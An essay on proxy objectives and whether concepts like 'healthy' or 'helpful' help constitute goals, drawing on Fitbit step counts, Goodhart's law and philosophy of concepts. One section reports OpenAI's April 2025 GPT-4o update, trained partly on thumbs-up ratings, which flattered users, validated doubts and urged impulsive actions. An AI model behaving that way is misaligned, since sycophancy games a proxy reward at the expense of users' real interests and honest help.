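# Do the concepts we measure with help make our goals? What the answer means for proxy objectives

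## Goals, concepts, measures and proxies

People and organisations often pursue things they cannot observe directly, so they measure something else instead. A school that wants its pupils to be educated looks at test scores, and a government that wants its citizens to live well looks at gross domestic product. Philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied how a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. Most of that work assumes that the goal existed before anyone measured it. But the concepts people use to state their goals, such as "education", "health" and "helpfulness", may only help them reach goals they already had, or may also partly determine what those goals are.

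A *goal* is what an agent is trying to bring about, for its own sake or as a settled end. A *concept* is a way of sorting cases, such as "healthy" or "helpful", that someone can use to state a goal. A *measure* is a procedure that assigns values to cases to track a concept. A *proxy objective* is a measure that someone optimises in place of a goal, which is called the *target*. A measure can become a proxy objective, or stop being one, when people change how they use it.

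### A person who counts steps

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) imagines wanting to become "healthy and fit". His goal is to feel good in his body, manage complex physical tasks comfortably, and stop feeling clumsy from too much time at a laptop. He describes this goal with the concept "healthy", which also covers many bodies and complaints other than his. The measure is the daily step count on a wrist tracker such as a Fitbit. The count becomes a proxy objective once he starts walking to raise it, rather than just reading it.

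These can diverge at several points. The tracker may miscount. *Keeping Pace with Wearables*, a review of earlier systematic reviews, cites an analysis of Fitbit studies in which the devices missed about three steps a minute on average. The undercount is much larger for slow walkers, the people who find walking hardest. *Criterion Validity of a Consumer Wearable for Step Counting*, a laboratory study of adults with lung cancer, compared a Fitbit with video. In the 14 trials at the slowest speeds, the video showed 25.2 steps on average and the device recorded 11.9.

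Even a perfect step count would not measure health itself. *Limitations of Daily Step Count for Assessing Health in Older Adults* acknowledges that the count is intuitive, objective and easy to take, but argues for considering how hard people walk as well as how much. The famous figure of 10,000 steps is even more loosely tied to health. It came from the marketing of a Japanese pedometer, the "manpo-kei" or "10,000-step meter", ahead of the 1964 Tokyo Olympics (Fortune, 2025). Researchers checked it against health outcomes decades later. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025) pooled studies that followed people over time and related their steps to eight kinds of outcome, including death, type 2 diabetes, mental health and falls. According to the epocrates synopsis, *7,000 daily steps associated with substantial reductions in mortality and chronic disease* (2025), people who took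 7,000 steps a day had a 47% lower risk of death than people who took 2,000, though other differences between the groups may explain some of this. Fortune reports that going from 7,000 to 10,000 steps added little benefit.

A measure also tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it, a rule known as Goodhart's law. Fortune (2016), relaying a report in the Wall Street Journal, described workers who won office step contests by strapping their trackers to hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and dogs. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day. The trackers were working much as before, but the counts no longer reflected how far their owners had walked.

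Aiming at steps can still be sensible. In the approach Nguyen describes, someone uses the count day to day, then pauses after a few months to ask whether their body works better and feels less broken. If it doesn't, they change the number or drop it, so the count continues to serve the goal. He reserves the term "value capture" for cases where an outside statement of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning without being modified.

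### An assistant that learns from ratings

The second example comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company's goal is for people who use ChatGPT to get real help from it. The concept is "helpful". OpenAI describes some of what it means by good behaviour in a document called the Model Spec, and leaves some to the judgement of experienced staff. One measure is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give a reply.

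OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that measure became a proxy objective. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training process scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

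OpenAI said that users sometimes give better ratings to more agreeable replies, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because OpenAI added the thumbs signal while also changing how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and thought that the model's memory of users made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

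Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used as a reward in training, so good results were weak evidence that the model was helping anyone. The testers were relying on their concept of how a helpful assistant behaves, and they could roughly tell that this model didn't fit it, though they had no number to show for it.

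### Does the concept serve the goal or help make it?

In both stories, somebody with a goal picks a stand-in for it, and the stand-in fails to serve the goal. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, analyses a formal version of this problem, which he takes from work on AI alignment. A state of the world is described by *n* features, each with a numerical value. A true utility function *u* takes all *n* features and returns how good that state is. A proxy utility function *û* takes only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Neth calls this a subset proxy and mentions two alternatives. A proxy can keep all the features but simplify the formula, for example by using *x + y* when the true utility is a weighted sum *αx + βy* with unknown weights. Or it can track something nobody values in itself but that is correlated with something people do value.

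Neth treats step count as one of the many factors on which health depends, which makes it a subset proxy. One could equally call it a correlated proxy, since few people would say that their health partly consists of steps. Thumbs ratings look like a correlated proxy too. For both kinds of proxy, *proxy failure* means that optimising the proxy objective *û* eventually lowers the target *u*.

The model assumes only that some *u* exists and that it stays fixed during optimisation. Nobody has to be able to write *u* down, and multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant changes nothing important.

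On what philosophers might call the *instrumental view*, concepts are tools that people judge by goals that exist independently, so "healthy" is a good concept so far as it helps people get what they already wanted. On the rival view, "healthy" and "helpful" partly make the goal, so someone without the concept, or with a different one, would not have quite the same goal. Which view is right matters because criticism of a proxy normally presupposes a target that the proxy can miss. If the concept helps to make the target, then redefining health or helpfulness may change what counts as a miss, and a critic has to say which target she means.

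### Three claims that people run together

The claim that "metrics shape our values" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The *causal claim* is that using a concept or a measure changes what people want. Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbits. They would not go to the opera with her because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's count. He guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because the number was clearer than anything competing with it. This single second-hand anecdote illustrates the causal claim but cannot show how common such a change is.

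The *availability claim* is that an agent cannot hold certain goals without certain concepts. In *Constitutive Rules*, the philosopher John Searle (2018) gives the example of his dog Tarski, who comes when called and obeys other simple commands but cannot be taught to play chess or vote in an election. Chess moves and votes exist only so far as someone represents them as such. Searle thinks this requires something close to human language, though he concedes that the point is arguable. Whether or not language is required, Tarski lacks the concept of checkmate, so he cannot want to checkmate the king, although he may want the wooden piece.

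The *constitutive claim* is that the concept partly fixes what would count as achieving the goal. *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (Butchard and D'Amico, 2018) discusses the British Ministry of Agriculture and Fisheries' grading terms for fruit. On Searle's reading, the ministry defined an "Extra Fancy" apple as one with certain properties, A, B and C. A grower who sets out to produce Extra Fancy apples therefore succeeds exactly when her apples have A, B and C. If the ministry replaces C with D, some of her apples may lose the grade even though the fruit hasn't changed.

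The constitutive claim worth arguing about is that the standard of success would itself have been different if people had sorted the cases differently. A weaker reading is that the meaning of the words used to state a goal determines what would satisfy it, which is true of every goal and settles nothing. Some facts don't depend on how people sort things. Searle gives the distance from the Earth to the Sun as an example of a "brute fact", a fact that depends on no institution. People need a system of measurement to state the distance, but the Earth would stay where it is if they switched from miles to kilometres or forgot about distance altogether.

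These cases show that no claim entails another. John and Shelley could have wanted to walk a lot before they had a tracker, so a measure can change what people want without first making the want possible. The Fitbit also didn't redefine health as steps. Nguyen mentions people who chase step counts even when it hurts their knees, and we can object that this harms their health only if health has some standard besides steps.

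The astronomer's goal of knowing how far away the Sun is supports the availability claim but not the other two. Tarski cannot have this goal, and a person needs the concept of distance to have it. But the concept does not determine which answer is right, and many people have the concept without ever wondering how far away the Sun is.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer shows that the constitutive claim can hold without the causal one, since rules can define a goal without making anyone want it. Lorini and Żełaniec (2018) retell the story in *The Background of Constitutive Rules*. The people of an imaginary Ruritania have our rules of chess but no notion of it as a game. Once a year, the priest of each community enacts it to learn the will of the gods, and they take white mating black to mean that the crops will flourish. The rules define checkmate there just as they do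 here, but nobody plays to win.

The same authors note in passing that people learning an unfamiliar game already expect there to be a way to win and are waiting to hear what winning consists in. This is enough to separate the constitutive claim from the availability claim, because it means a child can want to win at chess before she has any concept of checkmate, and whether she has won will still depend on the rules.

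### Chess, thirst and the cases between

Chess is the extreme case of a concept that fixes a goal. FIDE's *Article 1*, the opening of the international chess federation's laws, states the objective outright: attack the opponent's king in such a way that the opponent has no legal move. Whoever does this has checkmated the king and won. An arbiter can misread a position, but what she gets wrong is how the rules apply to it. Nobody can sensibly say that a position meets the definition and still is not *really* checkmate. There is no further target for the definition to miss. (Someone can say that a change to the rules would make chess a duller game, but then she is judging the rules by another goal, such as an enjoyable contest.)

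A thirsty dog is at the other end of the range. Tarski comes in from a run and goes to his bowl. He has no definition of hydration and seems to need none. If the bowl holds sea water, drinking it will not give him what he needs because of the state of his body, whatever anyone calls it. A sceptic might doubt that the goal is so clear and ask whether the dog wants water, an end to the dry feeling, or the right balance of salt and fluid. These usually come together, so we can't tell from his drinking which one he wants, though a vet's drip would supply the fluid without any drinking. This makes the goal hard to describe, but it gives little support to the constitutive claim, because none of the candidates was created by a definition.

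Health has something of both. Whether a walker dies early or falls and breaks a hip hardly depends on how she sorts cases. But *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* rests on a choice of outcomes, and the list could have been wider or narrower. It includes cognitive and mental health, but not Nguyen's feeling of clumsy brokenness as such. Now suppose a runner wants to be healthy and has a training plan that strengthens her heart but wears out her knees. She can use physiology to predict what the plan will do to each, but not to decide how much each should count. She may discover the weights by looking harder at what she wanted all along, as the instrumental view holds, or she may settle them by coming to think of health in one way rather than another.

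Helpfulness has the same mixture, perhaps with more of the chess in it. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list, the program either runs or doesn't. The April update was a different sort of failure, since the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. There is good support for saying that OpenAI had a standard all along and the ratings missed it, because the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI also admits that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Such uses raise cases that nobody may have classified yet as helpful or unhelpful. For example, a man about to send his brother an angry letter might ask the assistant to tell him he is right. Two people could agree about everything the reply will do to both brothers and still disagree about whether it was helpful.

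## The view that concepts serve goals we already have

In the disagreement over the angry letter, a defender of the instrumental view would ask what each person wants to use the word "helpful" for. A company deciding which replies to reward in training may need to draw the line between helpful and unhelpful replies in a different place than a friend deciding whether to recommend the assistant, without either being wrong about the facts.

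The argument for the view has three steps:

1. An agent has goals before it chooses how to classify things.
2. Many classifications fit the same facts.
3. So the better classification is the one that serves the agent's goals better.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nothing besides the facts and the agent's goals could make one classification better than another. Someone who thinks nature is already divided into kinds would reject this assumption.

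In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea, and *behemah* covers legged creatures that walk on land. Solomon wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and employs sailors, while the Ministry of Behemah employs people who hunt on horseback. Solomon can accept everything the traveller teaches him about genes and the tiny hairs on whales and still classify whales as *dag*. He would be wrong only if he added a false claim, such as that whales are as closely related to herring as salmon are.

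Chemistry provides a real example to support the second step. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, point to hundreds of alternatives to Mendeleev's periodic table. Some group the elements differently, and others arrange them in helices, circles or pyramids. One, made for the earth sciences, arranges the elements by their geological rather than chemical behaviour. The count probably overstates how much freedom chemists have, since bending a table into a spiral need not change which elements are grouped together.

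The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had earlier turned a similar idea into a method he called *explication*, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that many general laws can be stated with it) and as simple as the other three requirements allow. He thought the useful question was whether an explication was more satisfactory than its rivals, and that it made little sense to ask whether it was correct. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one because they could make more true generalizations about its members. Solomon, who wants oil, and the zoologists, who want general laws, can therefore both be right to sort whales as they do.

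### Concepts made for a purpose

In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou began studying categories that people put together to get something done, such as "things to take on vacation". *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts* (De Benedetto, 2024) describes how Barsalou thought people build them. Someone planning a vacation first pictures the event, with slots to fill, including what to take. She fills that slot with candidates from concepts she already has, like towels, passports and sunglasses. Then she ranks the candidates by how well they meet her constraints, such as being light, packing small and suiting the weather.

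The resulting category differs from "bird" in what makes a member typical. People judge a bird typical if it has the features most birds have, such as feathers and flight. They judge a thing to take on vacation typical if it comes close to the ideal for the trip, so a beach towel and a passport can both be very typical with almost nothing else in common. The vacation category also changes with the destination, the travel companions and the weather forecast.

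The category of things to pack for a trip is good evidence that goals can produce categories, because without the trip there would be little reason to group a towel with a passport. But the concepts "dog" and "tree" seem to work differently. People learn them mostly from examples, their content stays fairly stable, and they mainly represent what is there. A defender of the instrumental view can reply that an accurate, stable concept of dogs is useful for many goals, such as hunting, avoiding bites and choosing a pet. That is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, since almost any concept is useful for something.

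De Benedetto argues that several scientific concepts are more like the vacation list than like "dog". One example is hardness. A car tyre, a window pane and a diamond can each be a typical hard thing, and they have in common that each does well in the hardness test suited to its material. Biologists have changed their minds about what genes are, but they have kept wanting a concept for the unit of heredity that causes traits.

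He admits that one has to decide case by case, and that "energy", "acid" and "neutrino" look like ordinary concepts. He lists "temperature" first among the terms that a stable goal seems to hold together and later among the ordinary concepts, which suggests that the two kinds are hard to tell apart. His evidence also comes from other philosophers' histories of science, so it shows only indirectly what scientists have in their heads.

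### What people notice in a maze

Psychologists have tested part of the instrumental view more directly. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether people represent only those parts of a problem that matter to their plan. They call such a simplified picture a *construal*. In their model, a task has a set of possible states, a set of actions, rules for what each action leads to, and a utility function. A construal *c* keeps only some of the causes and effects in those rules. The agent works out the best plan *π<sub>c</sub>* for the simplified task and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the construal is

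VOR(*c*) = *U*(*π<sub>c</sub>*) − |*c*|

where *U*(*π<sub>c</sub>*) is how well the plan does in the real task and |*c*| is the number of causes and effects the agent had to keep in mind. Someone moving a coffee table might think about the table and forget the couch. Her plan works perfectly in her simplified living room, but in the real one she backs into the couch, and the real room is the one that counts.

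In the first experiment, 161 people recruited online each steered a dot to a goal through 12 mazes, each with seven blue obstacles. The model applies a penalty of one unit for each step and one for each obstacle kept in mind, so an obstacle is worth representing roughly when ignoring it would add more than one step. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The researchers split the 84 obstacles by whether the model gave them more than a 50% chance of being represented. This split predicted which obstacles had average awareness above the midpoint of the scale (χ² = 23.03, *p* = 1.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>), with an effect size of 0.52, which is large by the usual convention.

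People's ratings of their own awareness are not very reliable, and people might notice whatever is near their route. So the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but mattered a great deal in choosing it. In one version, 78 people saw the obstacles only before they moved. Afterwards they were shown two possible obstacles and picked the one they thought had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

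Two further groups did no planning. One, of 88 people, looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but did an unrelated task. The other, of 80, followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along routes that earlier participants had taken. After Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered, the model still helped to explain what the planners remembered. In another experiment, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they uncovered and for how long. The researchers also compared the model with ten other possible explanations, such as distance from the path or side effects of searching for a route. On each of nine measures, dropping the model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

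The results support the third step as a description of people, who do tailor what they represent to what they are trying to do. The design assumes the first step, so the results can't support it. The simplified task and the real task are defined to have the same utility function, and the experimenters gave every participant the goal by marking a square on the screen.

A construal in these experiments is also narrower than a concept. Participants left obstacles out but did not have to decide what counted as an obstacle, whereas the argument about the angry letter is over what counts as help. The model does not explain how people find good construals either. To make its predictions, the researchers' program tried every possible subset of the obstacles, which is 128 subsets for seven obstacles. A person who had to do that would save no effort by simplifying. The researchers say they did not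 intend the program as an account of the mental process.

### Alexander and Davis on redrawing categories

Alexander compares the edges of categories to national borders. As he tells it, Turkey holds a few square metres of land inside a Syrian village because an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks is buried there. The border looks odd on a map, but it gives the Turks what they want. A border can serve someone's goals badly, but it cannot be false. In the same way, he says, a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid but not false.

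Alexander wrote the essay after admitting a transgender man to a psychiatric hospital in severe distress. Most people fit all the usual criteria for "man" or none of them, but some fit only a few, and a community needs a tiebreaker for them. He argues that chromosomes and self-identification are both possible tiebreakers, and that preventing that much suffering is a good reason to choose self-identification.

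The blogger Zack Davis disagreed. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, he says he wrote about the philosophy of language because he thought people were getting it wrong for political convenience, and he names Alexander's essay as one of his targets. He thinks claims like "trans women are women" need empirical support and can't be made true by definition.

His general argument is that a category is a device for making predictions. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 8 at random and you have to guess it. Your best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. If you learn whether the number is odd or even, you have ruled out half the possibilities, but the average squared error falls only to 5. If you learn instead whether it is in the lower or upper half, you have again ruled out half of them, and the error falls to 1.25. The low/high categories are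 better for anyone who cares how big the number is. (A teacher pairing up children for a dance cares only whether there is one left over, and for her the odd/even split is perfect.)

Davis accepts that goals come in at this point. "Poison", for example, groups cyanide with hemlock because people care about human health, and a chemist with no interest in humans would have no use for the concept. But once someone has chosen what to predict, the data determine which categories predict it best. So Davis agrees with much of the instrumental argument but disagrees about the kind of goal that people may use in the third step. He distinguishes caring how well a model predicts some chosen data from caring about features of the model itself, such as which things get which label.

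Davis illustrates the second kind with a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which are red cubes without vanadium. The engineer who programs the sorting machine secretly has a stake in the supplier, and the factory pays $2 for every object labelled a blegg and $1 for every rube. So he stretches the definition of "blegg" to cover some of the rubes. Davis measures how well each set of labels predicts an object's colour, shape and vanadium content. The expected squared error is 13.63 with no label, 1.38 with the honest labels and 4.12 with the stretched ones. But the stretched labels score best if the engineer subtracts the supplier's revenue from the error. They make him money only because the factory still pays as if "blegg" had its original meaning.

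Davis concludes that people who make such redefinitions deceive others or themselves. A company that defined "helpful" as "rated thumbs-up" could fool itself in much the same way.

The argument is convincing about the engineer, but how far it extends is less clear. Suppose a dealer announces that his "gold bars" include silver bars with odd serial numbers. Customers who understand the announcement learn less from the label than they would like, but the label gives them no false beliefs. Davis thinks this is functionally the same as openly reserving the right to lie some of the time. That may be right, but one could equally conclude that making false statements at a rate everyone knows about isn't quite lying.

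People also use labels for things besides prediction, such as giving somebody responsibility for whale oil, as Solomon needed to do. Davis has a good reply when the label is meant to please. An employee who is given the title "Vice President" but keeps the same job will enjoy the title only as long as he or others half-believe it has its old meaning. The reply is weaker when someone wants the treatment that goes with a label and others give it knowingly. A hospital that calls Alexander's patient a man can still record his chromosomes and anatomy as accurately as before. Whether the word misleads anyone depends on what listeners infer from it, so an unusual boundary isn't enough to show that it does.

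In a note added later, which Davis dates to December 2019, Alexander denied that people can define words however they like without worrying about it. He wrote that definitions have consequences, including confusion and openings for deceptive rhetoric, and that the world usually suggests only a few plausible ones. The note puts his position closer to Davis's than the titles of their posts suggest. The remaining question is whether a label's effects on the people it describes may count alongside its accuracy. The instrumental argument gives no reason to exclude those effects, because its third step does not restrict goals to prediction. Davis's calculation still matters because it measures how much predictive accuracy is lost when a label is chosen partly for its effects, and that loss falls on the people who use the label to predict things.

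### Does the goal really come first?

Both sides of that dispute assume the first step, which is the easiest one to attack. Solomon wants to organise the production of whale oil, and he needs the concepts "whale oil" and "ministry" to want that. On the instrumental view, whether those are good concepts depends on some further goal, which he will state in further concepts. Similarly, Barsalou's holidaymaker can't plan what to take on vacation without the concept of a vacation. The regress objection is that if every goal requires a concept, and every concept is judged by an earlier goal, there is no first goal to start from.

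Dubova and Goldstone describe a similar problem in scientific evidence. Scientists hope to improve their concepts by checking them against data, but the concepts have already influenced the data. Researchers seldom look for differences between things in the same category, and their measurements are most accurate for the features that separate one category from another. As a result, a concept and the evidence for it can end up supporting each other. Dubova and Goldstone still think scientists can improve their concepts if they take this influence into account, so the parallel doesn't show that the regress is hopeless.

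One reply is that some goals are drives, which need no description. Tarski the dog is thirsty whether or not he has any concept of water, so the regress stops there, and a concept like "drinkable" can serve a goal he already has. But few of the goals that people measure are drives, and the rest are hard to derive from drives. High blood pressure usually causes no discomfort, so a drive to avoid discomfort wouldn't lead people to treat it. The runner can't work out from the ache in her knees how much it should count against a heart attack she might avoid in thirty years. The goals of education are even harder to derive from drives.

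People can also set a goal by pointing at a thing without describing it, as when a child wants *that* toy. On some theories of meaning, which De Benedetto traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam among others, a word like "water" covers whatever shares the underlying properties of the stuff people first attached it to, and descriptions only help to pick that stuff out. People could therefore want water before they knew what it was made of, and could mistake another clear liquid for it. If health worked like this, someone could point at a few vigorous eighty-year-olds and want "whatever those people have", and a bad definition of health could miss what she wanted. A critic of a proxy needs a goal like hers, which a definition can fail to capture.

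But pointing works best when the things pointed at share one nature. Even someone pointing at a glass of water may mean the water, the glass or a cold drink, and needs some idea of which. Pointing at the eighty-year-olds is less clear still, because one may have a strong heart, another a sharp mind and a third no pain. "Whatever they have" may not pick out any single thing, much as a tyre and a diamond have little in common besides passing their own tests.

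A more modest defence doesn't require a first goal. To judge a concept, a person needs only a goal that she can state without it. Solomon knows what whale oil is whether or not whales are *dag*, so he can take the concept "whale oil" for granted while he decides whether to call whales *dag*, and examine it later. This seems right for *dag*, for holiday packing and probably for a good deal of science.

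This view runs into trouble when the concept under review is the one we use to state the goal, as when someone judges a definition of "healthy" by whether it helps people to be healthy. She can try to restate the goal without the word, perhaps as a longer life, fewer falls and less depression, and ask which definition best serves those ends. But someone else may leave depression off the list, or care much more about falls. Each can say that her own definition serves the goal of health, and neither can settle the disagreement by appealing to that goal.

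## The view that concepts help make goals what they are

If concepts help make goals what they are, that would explain why we can't appeal to the goal of health to settle whether a definition of health should mention depression. That goal may be incomplete until somebody decides what health includes, because the decision helps make the goal.

The view that concepts help make goals what they are is more plausible for some wants than for others. The symposium paper *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021) separates two things that people call desire: urges or tendencies, and commitments, which are things a person thinks she ought to do. A smoker who is trying to quit has the urge to smoke whatever he thinks of it, while an actor who has agreed to smoke in a scene may have the commitment without any craving. Tarski's thirst is an urge, and no concept is likely to change what would quench it. But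 the goals that schools, doctors and companies try to measure are mostly commitments, and the arguments for the view are about commitments.

### Wanting a thing under a description

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that we can't make sense of someone wanting something unless we know what he sees as good about it. In her best-known example, a man says he wants a saucer of mud. If he denies that it is useful, pleasant, beautiful or good in any other way, we no longer understand what he means by "want". *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her as saying that he must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good".

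This suggests an argument from description:

1. People want a thing *as* something, such as healthy, fair or fun.
2. What they want it as determines what would satisfy the want.
3. They need concepts to want it as anything in particular.
4. So a change of concept can change what would satisfy the want.

Suppose a woman joins a gym and puts on two kilos of muscle. She has failed if she wanted to lose weight but succeeded if she wanted to get stronger, even though her body and the reading on the scales are the same in either case.

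So far, though, the conclusion is little more than the uncontroversial point that the meaning of the words used to state a goal determines what would achieve it. Losing weight and getting stronger are two different goals. The constitutive claim also requires that nothing besides her description could make "losing weight" the wrong account of what she was after. Anscombe doesn't show this and probably would not have wanted to. On her account, a person may be wrong to think that the thing they want has some good feature, but the feature must really be one of the many forms of good. A man who buys a quack tonic for his health is wrong about the tonic, but we understand him because health is worth having regardless of how he describes it.

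The most serious objection comes from the theory of reference that Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s. Just as people could want water before they knew what it was made of, they can want a cure for a disease that they badly misunderstand. An eighteenth-century ship's surgeon might have thought that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction caused by damp air. Drying out the lower deck would not have cured his crew, but lemon juice would have, and that cure was what he wanted, although he had no concept of vitamin C. A better description of scurvy would have corrected his beliefs without changing his goal. If "health" works like "scurvy", the goal will stay the same however badly people describe health.

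A defender of the argument can reply that not all words work like "scurvy". Putnam himself discussed jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different chemical compositions, nephrite and jadeite. Nobody could tell from the chemistry whether a jadeite bracelet was what jade buyers had wanted all along. They could have kept the word for nephrite alone, but they went on using it for both.

Health looks more like jade than like scurvy, because there may be no single thing that vigorous eighty-year-olds share, whereas a single deficiency caused the symptoms the surgeon cared about. Medicine can correct someone who thinks that running never hurts the knees, but correcting someone who doesn't count mood as part of health is harder.

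So the objection seems to defeat the argument from description wherever someone aims at one real condition. In other cases the argument is incomplete, because it does not show that the goal was ever open. The woman at the gym may have had a definite aim that she had not examined.

### Ends too vague to act on

Suppose two parents want a good education for their daughter. One school offers Latin and examinations, and the other offers plays, woodwork and a small farm. The parents know what both schools are like but still can't decide, because the idea of "a good education" leaves open which of these things it includes.

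Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, a study of Aristotle, distinguishes two ways in which something can contribute to an end. Some things help to cause an end that is already specific and settled, as a drug helps to relieve pain or a cloak helps to keep someone warm. Others are *constituents* of an end, which means that having them counts as achieving part or all of it. Acting in a Greek play would be part of a child's good education rather than a cause of it, if it belongs there at all, and the parents have to decide whether it does.

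The argument from vague ends runs as follows:

1. The end of a good education leaves it open whether some outcomes would count as success.
2. The parents can't choose a school without settling some of these cases.
3. The facts about the schools, together with everything else the parents want, do not settle all of them.
4. So the parents must settle some by adopting a more definite idea of a good education, and that idea partly determines what would count as success.

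Let *S* be the set of outcomes that clearly satisfy an end, *F* the set that clearly fail it, and *U* the set that are unsettled. A daughter leaving school unable to read is in *F*, while a daughter leaving able to build a chair but unable to conjugate a Latin verb may be in *U*. On this argument, deliberation moves some outcomes from *U* into *S* or *F*, and it can do so without moving any outcome already in *S* or *F*.

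Several philosophers have defended something like this. John Dewey held that people revise their ends as they learn what reaching them would involve, and Aurel Kolnai stated his thesis in the title of an essay, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls the step from a vaguer end to a more definite one *specification*. He contrasts it with finding means and with deduction. To deduce an answer, the parents would need a strictly universal rule, such as "every good education includes a foreign language", and could then rule out any school that taught none. Richardson thinks that the ends and norms people start with need not be universal. If the parents found a school that taught no languages but taught music superbly, they might narrow their norm to "a language, unless something equally demanding takes its place". They would not have deduced the narrower norm from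 the old one, and it is not a means to anything.

Richardson also states a doubt that he associates, with some reservations, with David Hume. Even if there is no contradiction in saying that people deliberate about their ends, it doesn't follow that they can change them *rationally*. On a common view, reason only picks the means to ends set by some non-rational process, such as desires that no argument can change. Richardson rejects this view, but he has to explain how the parents could specify their end without being arbitrary.

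His answer begins from the fact that everyone has more than one end. His doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, points out that a person's other ends bear on how to specify any one of them, and that they may conflict. The parents may want their daughter to see her grandparents every week, which rules out a distant boarding school. They may also want to treat her as fairly as they treated her brother, which may rule out fees that they refused to pay for him.

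A defender of the instrumental view could argue that this example supports it, because parents who choose the idea of education that best fits everything else they want are judging a concept by goals they already had. That is true as far as it goes, but "treating her fairly" is as vague as "a good education". It might mean the same fees, or the same chance to do what she is good at, and which of these the parents choose may depend partly on which school they have come to like. Their other goals narrow the choice, but probably not always to one option.

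The harder objection is that the parents had a definite goal all along and took a while to recognise it, so nothing was ever in *U*. On this account, when the mother walks round the farm, watches the children mend a fence, and says, "This is what we meant," she is recognising that goal.

Aristotle, whose ethics much of this literature draws on, offers some support for the objection. On Wiggins's reading, he thought that specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem. He also thought that bad people's choices show a misconception of the end, and that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than thinking it good because we wish for it. If people can misconceive an end, there must be something for them to get right.

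Aristotle wrote that we do not deliberate about ends, and Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks he meant it. Other scholars have tended to explain the remark away, fearing that it would make ends irrational, and to read him as allowing deliberation about how to specify an end. On Cammack's reading, Aristotle limits deliberation to practical matters within our power, and he excludes our ends because they come from nature rather than individual choice. People can still reflect on their ends and specify them, but this is another kind of reasoning. Her claim is about Aristotle's view, so it doesn't settle whether he was right about nature. It does show that someone can accept that people specify their ends and still deny that people make them.

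The mother's sense of recognition is rather weak evidence against this. She might have felt the same thing in the Latin classroom if they had gone there first. Suppose the parents visit the schools in the opposite order, with the same information and as much care. If every careful way of deciding leads them to the farm, we can reasonably say they discovered what they wanted. If one way leads to the farm and another to the Latin school, and they would stand by either choice years later, it is hard to see what fact about them beforehand made one choice correct.

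Even that result would not be conclusive, because each visit might have changed what the parents wanted, leaving them content either way for purely causal reasons. But someone who defends discovery would then have to say what the parents wanted before the visit, and what made Latin matter more or less to them than woodwork before they had thought about either. There is an answer for some parents, such as a father who has resented his own lack of Latin for thirty years and probably did know what he wanted. For many others, there may well be no answer.

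### Putting a concern into words

A man is angry about his salary and thinks he wants more money. A friend suggests that he feels slighted because a junior colleague now earns as much as he does. He sees that she is right, and from then on a raise would not satisfy him unless somebody also admitted he had been treated badly.

The philosopher Charles Taylor holds that in cases like this the new words do more than report a feeling. In his examples, someone's guilt or love changes when she comes to see that the guilt was false or that the love was a self-delusion. The argument from articulation needs two premises. One is that some concerns consist partly in how a person sees her situation, as resentment consists partly in seeing oneself as wronged. The other is that putting a concern into words can change how she sees her situation. It follows that articulating a concern can change both the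 concern and what would satisfy her. By contrast, the man's blood pressure may be up for the same reason as his temper, but describing it differently won't lower it.

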